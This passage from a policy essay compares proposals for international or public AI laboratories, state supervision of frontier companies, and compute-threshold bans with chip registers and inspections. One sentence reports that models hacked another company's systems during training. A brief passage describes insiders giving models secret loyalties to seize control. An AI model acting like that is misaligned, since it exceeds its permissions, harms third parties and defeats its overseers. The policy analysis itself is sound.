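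If MAGIC insisted on a mathematical proof, it could get stuck in the same way as the Island, and the plan would then amount to an indefinite halt plus a research institute. If it accepted evidence of low risk, its directors would be making judgements much like those company executives make now, so any improvement in safety would have to come from the directors having better incentives.

### The argument from removing competition

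The argument that they would have better incentives runs as follows:

1. Competition and the pursuit of profit push companies to skimp on safety.
2. A single public project, with all rival work illegal, has nobody to compete with.
3. A project with nobody to compete with can wait until its systems are safe.

Therefore moving the research into such a project would make it safer.

There is decent evidence that competition affects what companies do about safety. According to Miotti, the voluntary policies of 2023 allowed a company to set aside its own limits if it thought a competitor was creating unacceptable risks. Soni, in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next AI models*, reports that about 6 per cent of the compute Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week of July 2026 went to safety work. For research carried out by AI, the share was about 12 per cent.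 These figures are conservative, because when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Anthropic also wrote that it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on the pace of development. It did not say by how much or in which direction, but its chief executive was calling for a slowdown, so it probably meant that the safety share would rise.

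Competition also limits what outsiders can learn. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". The concern is reasonable for a safety-minded company, but the redactions left the public with METR's conclusions and without most of the reasons for them. A public laboratory might not be much more open, though, since MAGIC would keep its research secret to prevent theft and misuse.

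Companies sometimes put safety ahead of their competitive position. OpenAI published its perplexity figures even though they gave competitors a clearer picture of its progress, because it thought shared safety measures were more urgent. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Competitors also have reason to look for and expose faults in each other's products, and customers will pay for safer systems if they can identify them.

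Companies gain business by fixing problems that customers notice, such as an assistant ignoring instructions. But nobody can notice a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing control of a future model, and the company would bear only a small part of the damage. Competition therefore probably does lead companies to spend too little on that sort of risk, even if "skimping" is an unfair description of their work on other risks.

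A single project would have no rival only if the ban worked. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) considers a less ambitious plan, in which the United States and its allies merge their projects and China stays outside. The merged project would pool the companies' compute, which might extend its lead over China. A bigger lead would let it slow down later, when AI was passing from human-level to superhuman ability and safety work mattered most. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal the model weights, or by blockading Taiwan to slow the Americans. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas could also slow the merged project. Forethought was not confident about the overall effect on the race, but its best guess was that merging would intensify it.

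MAGIC is meant to avoid this by including China and binding everyone to the same ban. A version that left out a major power would face all the problems Forethought describes. Some rivalry would remain even under a complete ban, because teams inside one laboratory compete for computers, promotion and credit.

A project that can wait will not necessarily do so. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had good evidence that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb, but the Manhattan Project continued. Hausenloy and colleagues cite that project as a precedent for secrecy, but it also shows how momentum can keep a project going. MAGIC's members would have paid for its computers and been promised medical breakthroughs and enormous economic value, and some of them would want results before the next election.

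Waiting would also become harder over time. Hausenloy and colleagues, like Conjecture, expected to lower the compute threshold as algorithms improved. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban and give more people a reason to oppose it.

Still, the ability to pause would be worth a lot even if the laboratory used it only occasionally. Forethought argues that pauses of a few months could be very valuable once AI can do research, because far more labour would be available for safety work than is available now. Anthropic estimates that this stage is well under way. If a company paused for three months today, its rivals would put their own agents to work in the meantime.

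If the main benefit of MAGIC is delay, governments could get it by stopping everyone, including MAGIC, from developing more dangerous AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances while leaving people with access to current, safe applications. This would remove the danger that the laboratory itself builds something it cannot control. MAGIC's supporters could reply that somebody has to work out how to make advanced AI safe, and that part of this work needs advanced models. The strength of that reply depends on how much researchers can learn from existing models, and MAGIC's own programme begins with those.

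### One project or several

Hausenloy and colleagues concede that centralising safety research could make it less efficient, and that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress. If the only laboratory chose the wrong approach, there might be nobody outside it with the means to show the mistake. The argument for centralising is that every additional project adds another chance of an accident.

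Replacing several projects with one could reduce the risk of losing control of a system, but it could also reduce the chance of finding a reliable method of alignment. Suppose four projects each have an independent 5 per cent chance of losing control of a system. The probability that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19 per cent, so a single project would be safer if its own chance were lower than that. If each of the four also has a 20 per cent chance of discovering a reliable method of alignment, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59 per cent, which a single project would find hard to match. Real projects copy one another's methods, so the chances are not independent and the true differences would be smaller.

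This suggests that many groups should look for methods, but very few should carry out dangerous training runs. The MAGIC paper allows for something similar, with a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. It also expects some safety research to continue elsewhere. But the network would be harder to secure than a single facility, and researchers outside it could not freely study the models that most needed studying.

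Sharing the results would carry its own risk, because research meant for safety can make AI more capable. For example, Hausenloy and colleagues suggest that MAGIC might find a way to get the same performance from a smaller black box, which would leave less of the system to worry about. Anyone who applied the same method to the largest existing models could make them much more powerful. They therefore want MAGIC to vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Vetting would reduce the danger, but it would also slow the outside groups whose variety is supposed to compensate for having a single laboratory.

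Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) suggests that an international project restrict the most dangerous AI abilities, above all those that automate AI research, and promote helpful ones such as forecasting and ethical deliberation. This would leave companies with more to do and less reason to resist. It is uncertain whether anyone can separate the abilities so neatly, since a model that reasons well about forecasts may also reason well about algorithms.

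Public researchers might also know less about how people use AI. Hausenloy and colleagues quote Anthropic's chief executive as saying that some abilities emerge only after a million people have tried a model. If so, a closed laboratory will miss them. Supporters of MAGIC can fairly reply that they want to stop companies testing dangerous systems on the public. The laboratory would still need some substitute, such as large volunteer trials, or staff on loan from companies that sell less capable models. Forethought would have its international project hire one or more companies to develop the AI. This would keep commercial expertise involved but bring back some of the commercial influence that Hogarth wanted to remove.

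Forethought's main objection is that a single project would concentrate power. Private companies currently check one another to some extent. Each has the expertise to spot a rival's misconduct and a reason to publicise it, and each has to sell its best systems or lose customers. A single project would face neither pressure. It could keep its most powerful models for itself, and a small group inside could give them secret loyalties, so that they appeared to serve everyone while working for that group. Few people outside the project would know enough to detect this. In the worst case, the group could use the models to seize permanent control of a country.

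A well-designed project could reduce the risk by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its risk assessments, and keeping out of politics and the media. Forethought doubts that such rules would hold, because a sufficiently powerful project could ignore them, whereas a company that ignores its competitors goes out of business. Mainly for this reason, its best guess in 2024 was that a single Western project would do more harm than good, though it called the question very unclear. It also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI at under 10 per cent. Someone who thinks that chance is much higher, as Hogarth and Conjecture's founders appear to, could accept Forethought's whole argument about power and still prefer a single project.

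Much of this analysis concerns a project close to the American government. A multinational laboratory would spread control more widely, which is one reason Forethought tentatively favoured an international project in its later note. Each participating country would fear domination by the others and insist on safeguards. The note also reports growing hesitation about the idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to solve alignment than they did when its author began writing.

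## Other designs called a "CERN for AI"

Most institutions proposed as a "CERN for AI" would work alongside companies, and some would never train a large model, so a government could back one without wanting to close any private laboratories. In 2024 Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London, counted Hogarth among the supporters of an international laboratory for safety research, although his Island would have been the only place in the world allowed to build the most powerful AI.

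RAND proposed comparing its five concepts by using Porter's five forces, a tool that businesses use to judge how rivals, suppliers and customers will affect them. But Conjecture wanted to take research away from private firms, and for that purpose the designs can mostly be sorted by two simpler questions, whether the body builds frontier AI and whether anyone else may still do so.

| Design | Builds frontier AI? | May others build it? | What it needs from companies |
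|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive facility (the Island, MAGIC) | Yes | No | Their research, staff and models |
| Safety laboratory | No | Yes | Access to their models |
| Shared frontier project | Yes | Yes, at least at first | A growing share of their compute and expertise |
| Partnership of mid-sized countries | Yes | Yes | Perhaps rented compute and some data |
| European public laboratory | Perhaps later | Yes | Money and partnerships |

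If the body built nothing and nobody else could either, the result would be a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose.

### Laboratories for safety research

Companies tend to do too little safety research because everyone benefits from it, including companies that did not pay for it. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) therefore proposed an "AI Safety Project" modelled on CERN and on ITER, an international fusion experiment in France. It would employ leading researchers and engineers, have a large amount of compute, and obtain models through agreements with the companies that built them. Several of the authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, which may help explain why they proposed that companies provide access to their models but not hand over their laboratories. They thought Britain's Taskforce might grow into an international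 effort of this kind, or even one that built frontier systems.

Chatham House saw much promise in the idea. Such a laboratory could produce benchmarks, auditing tools and datasets for detecting harmful biases, which companies have little reason to pay for. It could also start work faster than a physics laboratory, because a data centre can add chips in batches, whereas CERN's largest collider took more than 10,000 scientists and engineers a decade to design and build. An intergovernmental laboratory would be better protected from political pressure than a national one. AISI's change of name and vocabulary in 2025 suggests that national bodies are exposed to such pressure.

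The main difficulty is that the laboratory would study systems it did not own. It would learn of new dangers after the companies did, and good researchers might not want to work somewhere that was always behind. Ho and colleagues also worried that the laboratory would draw safety researchers away from the companies, where they can see problems as they arise, and suggested joint appointments as a partial remedy. An exclusive facility would avoid this separation because the people building the models would move there too.

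The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* (2023) proposed "Sentinel", a British national laboratory that would research and test safe AI and supply expertise to both a British and an international regulator. It argued that nobody yet knows how to regulate advanced AI, so regulators need scientists who are working on the problem. AISI now does much of what Sentinel would have done, but the international regulator does not exist. Without it, Sentinel could report that a model was dangerous but could do no more about it than AISI can. Other governments might also hesitate to let a British laboratory supply the evidence for rules that bound their own companies.

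### When companies can refuse access

How much a safety laboratory can learn depends on its access to models. If researchers can only send prompts to a model and read its answers, they can look for dangerous abilities and try to make it misbehave. To find out how it arrives at its answers, they also need its weights and details of its design. Ho and colleagues thought this research might not need the latest models, which would make it easier for companies to agree to give access. That is probably true for developing new methods, but someone still has to test them on the newest models, whose dangers are the least understood.

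A company can have good reasons to refuse. Someone at the laboratory might copy the weights, train an imitation on the model's answers, or work out how the company built it. Any of these could destroy the company's commercial lead and give more people access to a dangerous model. Ho and colleagues suggest restricting the laboratory's membership, dividing sensitive information among its staff, and reviewing research internally before publication. These precautions would reassure companies but make it harder for other scientists to check the results.

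Companies can also limit access without refusing it, by delaying it until a model is nearly ready for release or by withholding the most informative documents. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both promised evaluators employee-level access. According to the blogger Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, they did let evaluators in but have not given them everything the promise implied, because they have intellectual property to protect. These companies had volunteered, and a company with something to hide would offer less, so voluntary access is likely to be worst at the companies where outsiders most need it.

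Depending on companies for access to their models could also affect what a laboratory publishes, even if no company threatens it. Only a handful of companies build frontier models, and a laboratory that loses access to one company's model cannot get the same model elsewhere. Before publishing a result that would embarrass a company, the laboratory's director would have to consider whether it might lose access the following year.

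Legislation could remove some of the companies' discretion. In May 2026 the American government's testing centre still worked through voluntary agreements, according to Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026). A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would cover any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The developer would have to hand over the model's code, training data and weights on request, and could not deploy the model without taking part in government tests.

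But a law like this gives the government that passes it access. An international laboratory would benefit from an American law only if the US government chose to share that access, and the government might well regard the weights of the best American models as a national secret. The safety laboratory would then depend on the goodwill of a government as well as that of the companies.

### Public projects that build their own models

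A laboratory that trains its own frontier models does not have to ask for access to them. In 2024 Sastry, Heim and colleagues discussed a joint international project in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. One of their co-authors, Miles Brundage, developed a version of his own after leaving OpenAI. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, describes a civilian project that a few companies and countries would start and others would join. It has four steps, which would overlap in practice:

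1. The members design and build highly secure chips and data centres.
2. They pool their safety research, test one another's models, and agree on rules for building more capable ones.
3. They combine compute, engineers and trade secrets to take AI well beyond human intelligence.
4. They share the benefits with the world, partly by distributing weaker versions of the resulting models.

Security comes first because thieves would otherwise take whatever the combined effort produced. Safety comes before capability for the same reason as in MAGIC.

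Companies could join gradually. One might commit 1 per cent of its compute, a competitor might match it, and the first might then raise its share to 3 per cent. They could also sign an assurance contract, a promise that binds no company until enough have signed. Brundage thinks companies might take part to avoid harsh regulation or nationalisation, or because the project would bring them revenue and prestige. They would probably need special permission under competition law, which makes no exception for cooperation on safety.

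Private companies would continue to exist, and frontier work outside the project would not necessarily be illegal. Brundage hopes that the project would get far enough ahead to slow down when safety required it. But the small steps that make it easy to join also delay this benefit. When each company has contributed 3 per cent of its compute, it can still use the other 97 per cent to compete. The project would get its lead only once companies had given up most of the resources they compete with, and the company that expected to win would have the least reason to go that far. Brundage also warns that a member with a secret project could vote to slow the shared one down while its own caught up.

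*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes that mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers", build frontier models together, without the United States or China. It argues that a country that relies on American or Chinese AI can lose access to it at short notice, while a country that avoids it may fall behind economically and militarily. The export controls that cut AISI off from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026 suggest that the worry about dependence is reasonable.

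It is less clear that the bridge powers could catch up. By Abecassis and colleagues' figures, the United States had computing power equivalent to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips in October 2025, about fourteen times the 79,000 of the other G7 countries combined. Abecassis and colleagues respond that DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France came fairly close to the frontier while spending less. They also point out that 87 of the 100 most cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that number includes people who moved to California years ago and may not want to return.

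Even if the partnership succeeded, it would take no research away from private firms and would add another competitor to the race. Its members might build more reliable systems than companies do, and having a frontier model would give them more influence in negotiations. Those are good reasons for a country to join, but they have little to do with the danger that Hogarth and Conjecture had in mind.

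Ho and colleagues also describe a "Frontier AI Collaborative", which would buy, commission or develop advanced AI for countries that cannot afford to build it. They base it on Gavi, an international partnership that funds vaccines for poorer countries. Governments could offer membership as a reward for accepting safety rules. A vaccine can do little harm if misused, but a general-purpose model that can repair a power grid's software can probably also attack it. Sharing its models more widely would help the Collaborative serve its members but make misuse harder to prevent.

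### The European public laboratory

Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, made one of the earliest calls for a CERN-like AI project in the *New York Times* in 2017. He argued that AI research was stuck and that neither universities nor companies were well placed to move it forward. Chatham House now cites him as a supporter of using the CERN model for safety research.

The European Union is interested in a CERN for AI in large part because it fears being left behind. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has called for such a laboratory, and the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, has written the most detailed plan for one. CFG's first report, *CERN for AI*, argued that the laboratory could give Europe the computers to build its own frontier models. Its 2025 blueprint, *Building CERN for AI*, proposes that the laboratory improve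 Europe's economy and security from the start, while laying the foundations to work on the world's most advanced systems later.

Its work would cover four areas: basic research on making AI reliable and understandable, building larger systems that use the results, applications such as managing electricity grids, and hardware. Basic research would get at least a quarter of the compute and staff budget, because CFG expected quick commercial projects to crowd it out otherwise. Most programmes would follow the model of ARPA, the American defence agency that paid for the forerunner of the internet. A director with a bold idea would get money and wide freedom to assemble a network of universities and companies. Sensitive work, such as AI for cybersecurity, would go to permanent teams inside the laboratory. CFG would accept a failure rate of about 90 per cent if the successful programmes were important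 enough.

The laboratory would need companies to fund it and to help turn its research into products. Their support is easier to obtain than their best models, but it brings commercial pressure into an institution meant partly to do what companies neglect. Reserving a quarter of the budget offers some protection. It also leaves three quarters that could go to building and selling AI, which European governments would find easier to defend to voters.

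The EU has since launched a much smaller project. In November 2025 the Commission began a pilot of RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. The Greek technology site InfoCom described it as a "virtual institute" that would coordinate computing power, data, researchers and funding across member states. The pilot received €107 million, with another €600 million to buy researchers time on Europe's planned AI "gigafactories". CFG had estimated that its laboratory would need at least €30 billion over three years.

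RAISE also depends on voluntary contributions from companies. The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* reports that in October 2026 the Commission asked companies and foundations to pledge models, computing time and training for scientists, and that Google DeepMind, Mistral and Nvidia were among the first to do so. As part of the scheme, Mistral and CERN itself will build a large AI model for physics. The programme is mainly about using AI in science, and it gives the EU no say over how Google DeepMind develops its next model.

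### Leaving the research in companies

The main alternative to all of these designs is to leave frontier research where it is and have the state supervise it. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an outline for an American law of this kind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues that companies have to slow down. The law would apply only to frontier companies and would have five parts:

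- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and report serious incidents.
- **Outside testing.** Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models for dangers in biology, cybersecurity and loss of control. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable.
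- **Evaluators inside laboratories.** Outside experts would have roughly the access of an employee, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
- **A waiting period.** For 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable model to help develop later frontier models, except for safety work. An agency could extend the wait.
- **Limits on the pace of progress.** An expert agency would set thresholds of capability, and companies could not pass them unless safety had improved to match.

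Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei prefers these thresholds to a cap on compute, the basis of Conjecture's plan, but proposes no values for them. According to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026), Anthropic has already adopted a shorter wait of 14 days for its own models and postponed training its next one from November to January.

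Compulsory access would solve much of the safety laboratory's problem, because a company could no longer turn the evaluators away. Zvi supports the requirements but doubts that they would have "teeth". A company could write a risk assessment that technically complied with the law but revealed very little. He points out that Anthropic already has one safety framework for a Californian law and another that it wrote for itself. Evaluators who worked inside the company would make it harder for the company to reveal so little, provided that they could publish what they found.

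Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. Even Amodei's much milder law could fail. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, but Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation they passed.

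### Supervision compared with an exclusive facility

Supervision seems about as good as an exclusive facility at stopping companies from releasing models that criminals could misuse. Testers can try to make a model help with a biological weapon before the public gets it, and the government can block its release if they succeed. This requires no treaty and lets companies keep selling useful products. Supervision seems weaker against theft, because each company would still hold its own weights and a thief would have several targets.

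Loss of control is harder, because the damage could occur while a company was training a model or using it internally. The power to stop a training run is therefore the most important part of the outline. But the government would have to decide that the risk was unacceptable, whereas MAGIC puts the burden of proof on its own researchers, so in doubtful cases Amodei's company would usually continue and MAGIC would stop. An earlier draft bill from Anthropic would have let the government block only models that threatened over $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Those thresholds are far below the catastrophes that worry Hogarth, but a regulator would still find it difficult to show in advance that a model could cause such harm.

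The waiting period directly addresses AI that builds better AI, which Conjecture's compute thresholds could easily miss. It would slow this process without stopping it, because a company's older models could continue the research during the wait. A company might also improve its models in small steps, so that none counted as much more capable than the last.

In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) thought that an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the danger. Even if every 90-day wait delayed progress by the full 90 days, it would take about four of them to gain one year. The limits on the pace of progress would have to provide most of the remaining time, and their effect depends on thresholds that nobody has set.

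Amodei also argued that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Amodei compared studying them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If that is right, MAGIC's original plan to begin with models like GPT-4 would have wasted some of the time it gained. The objection is much weaker against an exclusive facility founded now, which would have current models to study.

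Supervision has a clear advantage in limiting the concentration of power, because several companies would still compete. Each would have the expertise to notice if another was misbehaving, and they could keep trying different approaches to alignment. But Hogarth's complaint would still apply, because a few executives would decide what to build and the government could only say no. Amodei is one of those executives, and his company would survive under his plan but not under Conjecture's.

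A law covering every American company would ease the race among them, since none could gain by skipping the tests, but it would not bind anyone in China. To preserve the American lead while companies slowed down, Amodei would use export controls on chips, restrictions on Chinese access to data centres and better protection of model weights. That could work while the lead lasted, but it would also give China a reason to speed up. An exclusive facility would need a ban that applied to everyone, in China as well as the United States.

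## Banning the same research everywhere else

MAGIC would have a monopoly only if every country with enough computers stopped the same work at home. Each government would also want to know that the others had stopped, since a state that obeyed while a rival cheated would have given up its research for nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues explained how a ban might work but did not draft the legislation, and later authors have filled in much of the detail.

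### From thresholds to inspections

Conjecture wanted training runs to be supervised from its lower "Frontier Threshold" and prohibited from its "Horizon Threshold", but gave no number for either. Because companies would register their large runs in advance, the Taskforce could ask both the developer and the firm that supplied its computers what was running, and compare the answers. The EU's AI Act has since created something like the lower threshold, with extra duties for developers of general-purpose models trained on more than 10²⁵ FLOP. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed that figure by the end of 2028, so supervision alone could soon take a lot of work.

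Hausenloy and colleagues suggested prohibiting training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP outside MAGIC, a limit about the size of the largest run that Hogarth had counted in 2022. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 21 times as much. Developers outside MAGIC would therefore have had to train new models with less compute than a model already on sale had used.

Governments would enforce the limit through cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers in large data centres. Most AI developers rent from them, and the providers already measure what each customer uses, so governments could order them to refuse any run above the limit and would not need to build a monitoring system. This would work well against a start-up but badly where the developer and the provider are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so the government would be relying on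 Google to enforce the limit on itself.

A developer could also buy its own chips. Hausenloy and colleagues quote an estimate that probably only about 30 organisations could have assembled enough of them for a leading model in 2023, but they expected the number to rise as chips became cheaper. They therefore wanted a "chip directory" to track the hardware. Member states would also use export controls to keep AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment away from countries that did not join or broke the rules.

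Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, have turned the directory into detailed rules. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility. Each government would submit a register of these chips, with their locations and serial numbers, within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, and update it at least every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice. A broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, so nobody could hide working chips by reporting them as broken.

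New chips should be easier to track than old ones because so few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC produces around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors used in AI chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of a machine that the process requires. Inspectors could follow each chip from the factory to the data centre, but they would have a lot of chips to follow. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 TPUs, a single product line, in the third quarter of 2026, with the computing power of 2 million H100s. A quarter is about the time between two updates of the register. China also has its own supply chain. Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia uses the company's own Ascend chips and has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

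States would then have to check on one another. Scher and colleagues think a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because of its size and the power it draws. They think intelligence agencies can probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to know what the chips are doing. Training requires much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could insist on slow cables. They could also measure power and heat, or rerun some of an operator's declared jobs to see whether the results matched. If they still could not tell, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Chips that securely reported their own use would make these checks less intrusive, but Scher and colleagues expect them to take another two to five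 years to develop.

### What a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 70 billion parameters (another word for its weights) on 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token: two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct the model afterwards. The total is

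6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

Epoch AI gives the same figure for one of Meta's Llama 3 models. The run is more than six times the limit. To make it legal, the company could shrink the model to about 11 billion parameters or cut the training text to about 2.4 trillion tokens.

How long a run takes depends on the chips. According to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), an H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at a common level of precision, but training runs use only 20 to 60 per cent of a chip's capacity. At 40 per cent, 1,000 H100s would perform 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second and reach 10²⁴ in about 29 days. They would take six months to complete the whole 70-billion-parameter run.

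A data centre with 1,000 chips could reach the limit in a month, and Scher and colleagues are not sure anybody could find one that size. Their cut-off of 16 chips therefore makes more sense, because even at optimistic speeds 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit. The hard cases for inspectors are sites with a few hundred or a few thousand chips, which could break the ban and may be small enough to hide.

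Scher and colleagues estimated that between 50 and 100 models already exceeded the 10²⁴ FLOP limit in mid-2025. That fits with Epoch AI's counts from around the same time of 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ and at least 324 above 10²³. The number above 10²⁴ is probably well over a hundred by now, since Epoch AI expected about 30 models to have passed 10²⁶, a hundred times the limit, by the start of 2027.

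States have agreed before to limits below what they already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships. But unlike a scrapped ship, an AI model that its developer has deleted may still exist as copies elsewhere.

### When the same run does more

A limit on FLOP restricts the compute used to train a model, but developers keep learning to get more ability from the same compute. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If so, after three years a training run at a fixed limit could produce a model that would have needed 3³ = 27 times as much compute at the start.

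More recent estimates are higher. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, gives a best guess of about tenfold a year once it includes the later stages of training, or a thousandfold over three years. Anson Ho, who wrote it, gives an 80 per cent range of 2 to 50 times a year, which compounds to between 8 and 125,000 times over three years. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests an even higher rate. It tracks the models that reached each level of ability with the least compute, so it describes how quickly a follower using little compute can catch up with the leaders.

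Other evidence suggests a lower rate. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. They removed important innovations one at a time from small models and could explain less than a tenfold gain. Much of the rest seems to come from methods that help large runs far more than small ones. Ho calculates that their results imply efficiency improved about 2.2 times a year for runs of 10²³ FLOP.

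Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit over time as methods improve. The table shows how far the limit would have to fall in three years to hold AI ability constant, and how quickly 16 H100s, the largest group that could stay off the register, could then reach the lower limit. The times are based on Scher and colleagues' assumptions about chip speed.

| Gain in efficiency per year | Gain after three years | Lowered limit | Time for 16 H100s to reach it |
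|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2 times (from Gundlach and colleagues' results) | 11 times | 9 × 10²² FLOP | 66 days |
| 3 times (Scher and colleagues) | 27 times | 4 × 10²² FLOP | 27 days |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 1,000 times | 10²¹ FLOP | 18 hours |
| 60 times (MIRI) | 216,000 times | 5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 5 minutes |

At tenfold a year, someone with half a million dollars' worth of unregistered chips could exceed the lowered limit in less than a day. The register would have to cover smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually ordinary computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

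The bottom row should not be taken literally, because a ban would itself slow the gains. All these rates come from years when companies could experiment at any scale they could afford. If Gundlach and colleagues are right, developers stuck below 10²⁴ FLOP would keep the large gains that the best methods already bring at that size but miss the further gains from bigger runs, so the limit would hold back efficiency as well as scale. Ho finds this suggestive but points out that Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments only up to 10¹⁸ FLOP and extrapolated to 10²³.

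The other likely source of the gains is better training data, which a limit on compute would do less to restrict. Developers can train a small model on the output of a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's ability with about 3 per cent of the compute. A ban on new large models would leave the existing ones available for this purpose.

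Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, the Transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven. After a jump like that, a limit reviewed once a year could suddenly be two years out of date. Their draft treaty therefore lets the head of its technical body change a threshold immediately for 30 days, after which the governing council, at first only the United States and China, would have to approve the change.

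### Ways around the limit

Developers now do much of their work after the main training run, for example by having a model practise on problems whose answers they can check. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* notes that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on this later stage with a smaller model. Scher and colleagues would set a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training of existing models. Within that limit, a developer could train a model with 70 billion parameters on about 240 billion more tokens. The developer would not have to tell anyone about further training that used up to 10²² FLOP, or about 24 billion tokens for a model of that size.

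Compute used to run models is harder to control, because limits on training don't affect it. Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering, and Epoch AI found that on some benchmarks this was as big an improvement as the Transformer. Running a model is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that better algorithms alone cut the cost of a given level of performance by a factor of about three each year. Epoch AI calculates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while its computing power grew 2.6-fold. Even if every government banned large training runs tomorrow, the number of agents at work could keep rising.

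That matters because the agents do AI research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much just by running. A year later Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. Inspectors would now have to check what people were asking models to do, as well as whether anyone was training a new one. An agent improving a training algorithm uses the same chips and model as an agent fixing a bank's software. Scher and colleagues warned that such checks would become harder as models improved and might become impossible. AI research done by existing models is probably the biggest gap in any ban based on training compute.

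A cheat could also spread a training run across many small sites. If 16 chips need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, then 24 such groups working together could in principle do it in a month, with about $12 million worth of chips at 2025 prices. The run would be illegal, because the draft treaty counts chips as one cluster if they are networked to work together, however far apart they are, but no single site would look suspicious. The best protection at present is that training across slow connections wastes a lot of time, and Scher and colleagues would ban research into reducing that waste.

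Governments could not recall open-weight models, which anyone can download. Two of them, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, took about 4 × 10²⁴ and 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Governments could forbid large modifications to these models, but the best one released before the ban would remain available to everyone, including people who ignored the ban. The longer governments spent negotiating, the better that model would be.

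### The draft treaty

Scher and colleagues presented the newest full design for a worldwide ban at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). It is an agreement of fifteen articles, each with a commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states through an Executive Council, as its first two members. A technical body would keep registers and organise inspections.

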